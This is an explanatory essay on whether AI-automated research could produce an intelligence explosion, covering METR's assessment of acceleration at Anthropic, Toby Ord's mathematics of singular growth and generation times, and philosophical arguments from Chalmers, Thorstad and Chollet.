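Cotra infers that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She starts by treating METR's result as a doubling in the growth of effective compute. This assumes that the index rises steadily with each doubling of effective compute and that well-specified tasks are a fair sample of what AI can do.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training computing power and software efficiency. If training computing power grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra growth. The required speed-up in software progress is then

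2 + (old growth rate of computing power / old growth rate of software)

Software progress has to triple if software and computing power used to grow at the same rate, or become 2.5 times as fast if software used to grow twice as fast as computing power. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra also assumes that experiments and labour matter equally to software progress, and that the elasticity of substitution σ is exactly 1. If computing power for experiments stays on its old path, software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Changing σ while keeping the weights equal changes this result a great deal.

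| σ | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.71 | 5.3 times | 23 times |
| 0.5 | Unlimited | Impossible |

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human staff grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. She guesses that after several months of this, researchers need to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. She means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. With the earlier value of 0.6 for λ, a company would need about 46 times as many researchers to get the same effect.

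Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her figure. The match is weak confirmation. In a May review, METR (2026) had found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

The assumption about experiments is the most doubtful step in the reasoning. If Anthropic increased its computing power for experiments in step with AI's help, as Tadepalli expects, labour only has to be 2 to 3 times as productive to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast. So the same doubling is consistent with anything from a modest to a very large boost in labour productivity, depending on how much Anthropic increased that computing power, which outsiders don't know but Anthropic does.

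Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her last step shows why it might not compound. If AI's help has to grow from perhaps sixfold to tenfold just to keep progress at twice its old pace, much of each improvement goes into offsetting the growing difficulty of research. Progress will accelerate further only if AI's help grows faster than that.

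### Google DeepMind's report and Anthropic's threshold

A month before METR published its assessment, Google DeepMind had reported the opposite about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states in one heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and in another that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and greater investment.

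In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). This need not contradict the October report. If research is getting harder, AI could be contributing a lot while the overall pace stays the same. Google's situation may also have changed within weeks, or an executive talking about new products may have spoken less carefully than he would in a safety report. Nobody outside Google DeepMind has studied it as METR studied Anthropic, so the apparent difference between the companies could be real or could come only from how each was measured.

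Anthropic had decided in advance how much acceleration would count as dramatic. As Cotra describes its safety policy, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and if automation by AI plausibly explains the increase. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

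METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thought the assessment showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, a judgment based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

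Plausible values ran from 1.3 to 3, so no measurement available in 2026 could show whether Anthropic was above or below 2. A threshold that takes expectations into account can be applied without waiting for a clear answer, which is sensible if progress might speed up sharply in the meantime. But a company's expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than its data.

### What the study adds to the four disputes

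The assessment provides little evidence about how far useful intelligence can rise. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, so if there is a low ceiling on well-specified tasks, Anthropic had not obviously reached it by October 2026. But its AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life", or early indications that such contributions might come soon. Data from systems at that level don't show where progress will stop once AI is far beyond the people who build it.

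If METR is right about the cause, a company can roughly double its pace while people still do the most important work. That fits Anthropic's view that most progress comes from persistence, and it weakens the argument that AI needs good research taste before any large speed-up can happen. The study doesn't show how much superhuman research taste would add, because no system in it was known to have it.

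The study is most relevant to what limits self-improvement. AI is helping to make better AI, and by METR's account it helps enough to noticeably raise the overall rate of progress. This is hard to reconcile with the view that extra thinking adds nothing without more large experiments. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, for example, no amount of labour could produce the two-and-a-half-fold or threefold rise in software progress that a full doubling of the overall rate implies. Someone who believes in such a tight bottleneck has to say that the true speed-up was smaller, that something other than AI caused it, or that Anthropic also ran many more experiments. Anthropic could check the last of these in its own records.

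METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A year is also short compared with the decade or more the model-based estimates try to cover. As Ord argues, a speed-up over a limited period does not prove that an explosion has begun.

The assessment helps to value a lead only by showing how much progress a given lead in time represents. If a company is moving at twice the old pace, a rival six months behind it is missing what used to be a year of progress. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI's faster pace put it ahead for a while, and then Anthropic sped up too and caught up. Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests that it thinks rivals could use its knowledge quickly, in which case secrecy helps protect a lead. None of this shows how much economic or military power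 a year's lead would bring.

### Measuring becomes harder

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published new test results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends with a warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. It had added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than those in its earlier tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, they produced none that its staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

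The existing tests are running out of difficult tasks. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling about every four months, that interval spans more than a year of progress. Anthropic's index has a similar problem, because the company's models now come close to full marks on more and more of the benchmarks the index uses.

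Longer tasks are expensive to time. To time two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, an evaluator has to pay for 3,200 hours of work, and tasks lasting a month would need about five times as much. At the recent pace of progress, a test with tasks up to four times as long as the best model can manage would be useful for about eight months.

Trials that compare work with and without AI have become less reliable too. METR (2026) found in February that software developers were reluctant to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. A trial without such tasks misses some of the cases in which AI helps most, so it probably understates the speed-up.

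Even precise scores would leave open whether equal steps on the scale reflect equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If an AI's underlying ability improved steadily, its progress would appear fast over the first range and slower over the second.

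Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. One degree is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that one point on a capability index is the same gain for a weak model as for a strong one. If points near the top are easier to get, part of Anthropic's doubling comes from the scale, and if they are harder to get, the true acceleration was larger than METR's figure. More data from the same index would not settle this, but a company could check the index against a quantity with natural units, such as how much less computing power it needs each year to train a model to a fixed standard.

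## Whether growth so far can reveal an explosion or a plateau: Toby Ord's analysis

Even if a company solved the problem of units and had an exact record of its AI's capability for every day of the past ten years, it would still have to work out whether progress was heading for an explosion or a plateau. People already argue about this from much rougher records. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes a September article in which Ramez Naam argued that an explosion was not imminent, partly because progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. Less than six weeks later, METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but they doubt that an explosion is likely because each further step has cost more than the last.

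Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, proved that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, even a perfect record of growth so far would not be enough to tell whether an explosion or a plateau lies ahead. His proof depends on how long capability takes to grow from one level to the next.

### The blow-up condition

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth equation has the form dA/dt = kA^p, where k is a constant and p stands for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which Ord calls r. Economists use a power of A because it is convenient and covers both slow and fast growth. Nothing known about AI research requires it. Ord therefore starts from a more general equation:

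dA/dt = f(A)

Here f can be any rule that gives the speed of progress at each level of capability. The time needed to get from one level to another works like the time for a car journey. A driver who knows the speed on every short stretch of road can divide the length of each stretch by the speed and add up the results. For growth from A₀ to A₁, the sum is

time = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁

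Growth is singular (it reaches infinity at a finite date) if this total stays finite however large A₁ becomes, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. He also requires f to stay above zero throughout, since otherwise growth would stop.

If f(A) is A^p, the total time is finite whenever p is above 1. In the usual models, then, all growth that is faster than exponential is also singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this need not hold when f is not a power of A. If f(A) is A × log A, using the natural logarithm, A eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but the total time is infinite, so A is still finite on every date.

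The condition also explains why past growth can't settle the question. Any observed stretch of the curve took a finite number of months, so it adds a finite amount to the total. Whether the total is finite therefore depends only on the part nobody has observed yet. This is a problem for sceptics as well as believers, because progress could be disappointing for a long time and still become singular later if f rose steeply enough at higher levels.

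### Three curves that look the same

The usual test for an explosion is whether the elasticity of f is above 1, which means that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises the speed of progress by more than 1 per cent. For the curve A^1.1, the elasticity is 1.1 everywhere. For A log A, it is 1 + 1/log A, which falls slowly towards 1 as A grows. When A is e^10, or about 22,000, this is also 1.1, so measuring the elasticity there would give the same result for both curves.

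A third curve, A^1.1 × (1 − A/K), has a ceiling at K. If K is very large, the part in brackets is almost exactly 1 at this point, so the curve's elasticity is also about 1.1.

All three curves in the table start at 22,000 with the same initial speed, set so that the second curve takes a year to make its first tenfold gain. The ceiling is a million times the starting value.

| Gain since the start | A log A | A^1.1 | A^1.1 with a ceiling |
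|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 12.1 months | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 100-fold | 22.1 months | 21.5 months | 21.5 months |
| 1,000-fold | 30.6 months | 29.1 months | 29.1 months |
| 100,000-fold | 44.7 months | 39.9 months | 40.1 months |
| 10-billion-fold | 69.7 months | 52.5 months | Never |
| Infinite | Never | 58.3 months | Never |

After a year, the first two curves are about three days apart. After a thousandfold gain they are about six weeks apart, so a record far more accurate than any real one could by then favour one over the other. Even that record couldn't reveal the ceiling, which at that point slows progress by only 0.1 per cent.

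A critic could reply that every forecast has this weakness. Someone can always draw a curve that fits the past perfectly and then changes direction strangely, but we don't normally take such curves seriously. Ord partly agrees. He thinks an elasticity above 1 should count as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it.

But the rival curves here are not strange. Every real process presumably has a ceiling, and Ord suggests how A log A could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results, each researcher's contribution might rise with the logarithm of A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this formula because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that the formula applies only within a narrow range, since a little duplicated effort would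 push growth back below it.

Human population is a real example of growth that fitted a singular curve well for a very long time. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to a p of 2. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to about two thousand years of data and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked within a few years of their article and has since fallen by more than half. The population on the predicted date was a little over 8 billion.

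*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses Sergei Kapitza's population model to argue that such curves can describe growth precisely for a limited period even if they fail later. That is a fair defence, but it was hard to tell from the population data when that period would end. Families began to have fewer children for reasons that weren't in the equation.

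### Why the length of the loop matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if AI became slightly better every second and immediately put the gain to use. In practice, an AI helps design a successor, which the company must train and test before it can start work on the next one. Generation time is the length of this cycle.

If every loop takes the same time, singular growth is impossible, however large the gains. Suppose each loop takes six months. The first doubles AI's efficiency, the second multiplies it by four, and the third by sixteen, with each gain the square of the one before. After five loops, or two and a half years, AI is about two billion times as efficient as at the start. But only a finite number of loops fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency is never infinite. The same holds if loops get shorter but can't go below some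 minimum length.

Growth can be singular only if infinitely many loops fit into a finite time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen. Human engineers were doubling computing speeds about every two years. If AI running on the same computers took over the engineering, each doubling would make the AI twice as fast and so halve the time to the next doubling. The doublings would take two years, one year, half a year and so on, which add up to four years. In this model, AI labour becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

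The loops must shrink towards zero, and they must do so fast enough. The next table compares four patterns that all begin with a 12-month loop.

| Length of loop number n | Time for 10 loops | Time for 1,000 loops | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 10 years | 1,000 years | Infinite |
| 12/n months | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | Infinite |
| 12/n² months | 18.6 months | 19.7 months | 19.7 months |
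| Half the previous loop | 24.0 months | 24.0 months | 24.0 months |

In the second row, the thousandth loop lasts about nine hours, and the total still grows without limit. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who extended Solomonoff's model, had noticed the same dividing line. Growth becomes singular if machine speed rises with n², but not if it rises only in proportion to n.

Ord proves that singular growth requires two things: the loop times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and capability must grow without limit as the loops continue. Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Adding a small, fixed amount of capability per loop is enough if the loop times shrink as in the third row, but even astronomical gains per loop aren't enough if they shrink as in the second.

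A doubling time depends on both the length of a loop (the generation time) and the size of the gain, so it can fall towards zero just because the gains are getting bigger. Falling doubling times therefore show that growth is faster than exponential, but only a falling generation time could make it singular. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after. Someone used to the standard equation would assume that the measure would reach infinity by some date, but if the pattern continued, it would still be finite on every date.

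Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Loops that take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the program that directs it, affect only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements. Eth and Davidson's calculation, in which any number of training runs fits into 20 months, requires the runs to keep getting shorter. If no run could take less than a week, the runs would stop getting shorter after about 18 months, and progress from then on would depend on how much each weekly run added.

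### The phases of an explosion and its ceilings

Ord considers it plausible that each loop would improve AI by about the same proportion. If so, he expects four phases. First, progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, the loops get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the loops are about as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows and levels off near a ceiling.

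For example, if each loop makes AI 50 per cent better, two loops a year make it 2.25 times as good each year. If the loops shrink from six months to one, AI becomes about 130 times as good each year, although the gain from each loop is no larger. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled would fit the beginning of the second phase. But a single increase in pace would also fit a one-off speed-up, and we can't tell from it where the fast phase would end.

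Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling. The last column of the table adds a rough judgment about whether further research could raise each one.

| What sets the ceiling | Why it might apply | Could research raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, can lose a game that starts out unequal and can't predict everything | No |
| Matter and energy | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow | Very slowly |
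| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | Yes, but new chip technology can take decades |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | Yes, with a different design |
| Training data | The data lack much that people know from context or can't put into words | Partly, by collecting more |
| The AI that starts the process | Its weaknesses may stop progress before any other limit applies | Yes, by starting again with a better one |

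Any of the other ceilings could stop an explosion before it reached the first, perhaps long before. People often assume it would reach the first, so they picture its result as a nearly perfect reasoner. Two companies that began with different AIs might also plateau at different levels. Even a ten-year plateau would be weak evidence of a permanent limit, because the invention of a better kind of chip could set off another explosion.

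Economic models of research usually leave ceilings out. Diminishing returns in these models make each gain harder by a constant proportion, which can slow progress but never stop it. Ord points out that the models behave this way because they use a power of A. To represent a ceiling, a modeller can subtract a second term that eventually cancels out all further progress. This term is close to zero at first, so early data contain almost no information about it.

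### When infinity is only a feature of the scale

Whether growth counts as an explosion also depends on how it is measured. Engineers often measure a machine's reliability by its average time between failures. Similarly, a system that makes a mistake in 10 per cent of its tasks averages ten tasks per mistake. At 1 per cent it averages a hundred, and at 0.1 per cent a thousand. If it then stops making mistakes, the average becomes infinite, although its success rate rises only from 99.9 to 100 per cent.

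Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves in a similar way. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. It will complete about half of all 69-hour tasks, so its time horizon is about 69 hours. At a tenth of that error rate, its horizon is about 690 hours, and with no errors it is infinite. Such an AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or lack original ideas, and another AI could be far more capable on harder problems. Time horizons could therefore rise steeply without an intelligence explosion. This is a reason for caution about Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns, which relies on growth in the time horizon.

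Ord borrows a distinction from physics between infinities that come only from the choice of coordinates and those that do not. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained the first kind at the outer boundary and the second at the centre, though physicists took decades to establish that the one at the boundary disappears in different coordinates. An infinite time horizon is like the infinity at the boundary, because it disappears when one measures reliability instead.

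Other changes of measure, such as using a chess player's Elo rating instead of their strength, can make acceleration appear or disappear, but they can't change whether growth is singular. If the player's strength became infinite, the rating would too. Companies now try to determine whether progress is accelerating, which depends more on the choice of scale than whether growth is singular does. But nobody can observe in advance whether growth will be singular.

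### What companies could record

Based on his mathematics, Ord proposes requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the first, long stage of training and for the later training on problems with checkable answers. These times are measured in days, so the uncertainties about capability scales don't arise. Companies already know when a training run began, when it finished and when their researchers started using the result. Ord also recommends studying how far and how quickly the loops could be shortened, which is harder because it means forecasting technology that doesn't exist yet.

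Training time, an important part of the loop, has so far become longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training runs for leading language models had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expected this to end around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months would probably not be worth the money. The trend is weak evidence against an explosion, since companies chose longer runs to build larger models and could choose shorter ones if speed became more valuable. A company can also improve a model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. Several loops of different lengths run at once, so a single figure for generation time could be misleading, and regulators would probably need one for each main stage.

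In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) identifies another quantity that past growth doesn't reveal. In the standard equation, progress can be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible because no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, build and test improvements, one round after another. In his model, useful research effort is limited to the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current methods can divide up and coordinate.

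Trammell thinks research has usually been limited by the effort available rather than by how much effort can be coordinated. If so, historical data contain little information about the coordination limit, which could start to hold research back once AI multiplies the number of researchers. If methods of coordination improved as fast as research effort grew, an explosion would go ahead as usual. If they improved more slowly, the explosion could be slower, or AI might only raise the growth rate to a new steady level. In Trammell's model, past data can't show that an explosion will happen, but they can rule one out, because software that has improved more slowly than research effort would not explode under either limit.

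This limit is easier to study than the far end of Ord's curve. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. Experimenters could see at what group size extra agents mainly repeat each other's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

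### The next few tenfold gains

Governments may not need to know whether growth is singular. Smith doubts that the debate about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion at all, and Ord points out that self-improvement could be dangerous without one. If AI merely made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress every year. (In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he also said that self-improvement might not work.)

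*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* defines an explosion in these finite terms, as years of progress compressed into months or less. It uses average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from earlier estimates, and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast after roughly 17 months and about 8.5 doublings, which is a 360-fold gain in efficiency. The three curves compared above reach that gain within about a month of each other, even though one goes to infinity and another ends in a plateau.

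The forecast is fairly robust to one doubtful input, the λ of 1.40. That value means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas the growth equation normally assumes λ is at most 1. Lowering λ to 1 and reducing β in proportion, so that r stays the same, delays the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23.

The calculation also treats improvement as continuous. By the ninth doubling, software efficiency is doubling in about 15 days, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* itself notes that training runs can take three months or more. If AI researchers had to wait three months for each new model and worked at a constant pace in between, they would pass the tenfold mark after 21 months instead of 17. With a nine-month wait, they would pass it after 27 months. Waiting for new models would therefore delay the first tenfold speed-up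 by months, which matters to a government trying to prepare but doesn't change the overall forecast.

Beyond that point it makes a much larger difference. In the continuous version, software efficiency reaches infinity about two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. With three-month loops, the next model isn't ready by then.

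## Whether general arguments can set limits on self-improvement: Chalmers, Thorstad and impossibility proofs

Even if records of past growth can't show whether self-improvement will lead to an explosion or a plateau, a general argument might. Self-improvement might stop at one of Ord's six kinds of ceiling, but he doesn't claim to know how high they are. Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to prove that it must continue, and others that it must stop.

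### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an explicit argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose a premise to deny. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

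1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that no obstacle, such as a disaster, a resource shortage or a decision not to build a successor, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or AI systems won't want to continue.

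Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. This premise looks safer now than it did in 2010, when he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The second premise requires AI to be made by a method that people can easily improve. Machine learning probably qualifies, but copying a human brain into a computer may not, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original.

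The argument depends most on its third premise, which in turn depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, an AI that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence, and Chalmers suggests that a hundredfold gain might be enough for that, given a suitable scale.

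In the table, the first AI improves on its designers by 10 per cent, and later gains either stay the same or shrink.

| Each gain, compared with the one before | Generations to a tenfold gain | Generations to a hundredfold gain | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same size | 25 | 49 | No limit |
| 1 per cent smaller | 28 | 65 | 17,000-fold |
| 5 per cent smaller | Never | Never | 7-fold |
| Half the size | Never | Never | 1.2-fold |

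Returns diminish in every row but the top one, yet in one of those rows AI still becomes a hundred times as intelligent, just 16 generations later. Critics and defenders therefore both have to show how steeply returns diminish.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains can converge, as in the bottom rows. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which excludes such a series. This definition answers the logical objection but leaves open whether such generations would exist. Chalmers agrees that proportionality is the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

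A teacher in one of his audiences offered a parody in which we train a superteacher, who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better probably can't make pupils 10 per cent better at teaching. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't support the conclusion. It is a question of fact whether designing AI differs from teaching in this respect.

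### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is Alan Turing. He says Turing's design ability was only slightly above average, yet Turing designed a computer when most people could have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer. He adds that it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all.

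Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing exponentially or faster over many orders of magnitude. One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014 only because companies made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

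The chip example can also support the other side. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled just over four times. Dividing the first figure by the second, as economists do for software, gives an r of about 5. If computers had been doing the research and nothing else had slowed it, each doubling would have come sooner than the last. Diminishing returns are already part of the growth equation, and Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders include them in their models.

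Much therefore depends on Thorstad's next two reasons, bottlenecks and physical constraints. Better chips require mines, factories and electricity, and transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. A software explosion could happen without new factories, but he argues that programs have bottlenecks too. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be reduced, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. This is correct, but a tenfold speed-up in AI research would still be enormous.

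Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in weather prediction and in chess and Go ratings. The ratings are weak evidence, because a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in playing strength. He invites those who disagree to name a measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate, although its growth also depends partly on the choice of scale.

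His point about units is harder to answer. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Anyone who predicts that AI will become a thousand times as intelligent has to explain what that means and why it would bring great power. Chalmers acknowledges part of this problem when he notes that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

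### How heavy the burden of proof is

Thorstad's most general reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means that a claim has a low probability before anyone considers the evidence for it. Bayes's rule gives the size of the burden:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

To reach even odds, someone who gives a claim one chance in a thousand needs evidence about a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, while someone who gives it one chance in ten needs evidence only nine times more likely. The rule that less likely claims need stronger evidence is sound, but people don't agree on how likely a claim is to begin with. For instance, Hanson's growth record from the 2008 debate would make another jump in growth seem less extraordinary than Thorstad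 thinks it is.

The starting point also depends on how much growth the singularity hypothesis requires. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments behind it and is less vulnerable to the objections. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly describes rapid changes that matter for safety as credible, and the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable.

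Thorstad cites two defenders whose minimum target is an AI 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and a gain of that size may go no further. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has lately, it will rise a thousandfold in a little over six years without accelerating. This doesn't refute Thorstad, because efficiency isn't intelligence, but a thousandfold gain in a relevant quantity is not extraordinary in this field.

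Kirk-Giannini and a reader disagreed about whether running twice as many AI researchers doubles research effort. Kirk-Giannini imagined a company that could copy one talented researcher, Ava. A company hiring humans has to settle for less talented people as it grows, while every copy of Ava is as good as the first and can retrain in a new subject. The reader answered that a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science needs people who disagree. Both effects are probably real, and a company could study them now by comparing teams of identical AI agents with mixed teams.

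### Chollet's argument from the environment

Other critics have argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always skill at solving particular problems with a particular body in a particular environment. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive. If so, improving the brain alone soon stops helping, because the body and environment limit what it can achieve. Chollet added that most human problem-solving ability is in books, tools and institutions, and that no individual has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves.

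The essay appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem. If all possible problems are equally likely, every method of solving them does equally well on average. For example, if every sequence of ten coin tosses is equally likely, any rule for predicting the tenth from the first nine is right half the time. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is full of patterns, unlike a world chosen at random from all possible worlds, so some methods do work better than others, and the theorem doesn't limit how much better.

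The rest of the essay argues from experience. The argument is convincing about a single program that rewrites itself in isolation, but much less so about an AI company, whose AI researchers would have the same libraries, tools and computers as its human researchers. An AI that runs experiments is using its environment in the way Chollet thinks necessary, though it would still have to wait for the results.

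### Limits from logic

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list, then it can't prove some true statements about numbers. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from this that human minds can do things no machine can. They have to assume that people can reliably recognise truths that a given machine can't prove, a claim that Chalmers and many others reject. The theorem also applies to all systems that meet its conditions, weak or strong, so it doesn't set a limit at the human level or any other particular level.

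In a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Selmer Bringsjord uses a different result from the theory of computation. An ordinary computer, working only with its own resources and digital inputs, can't create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can. This prevents superintelligence only if it requires such a machine. Chalmers replies that ordinary computation allows for the full range of intelligence from a mouse to Einstein, with no sign that Einstein is near the upper limit. If physics allows more powerful machines, an AI that can act on the physical world might build one.

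*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. Suppose the new version of a program runs some unrelated computation and then does its job better than before. The new version is an improvement only if the unrelated computation finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every computation.

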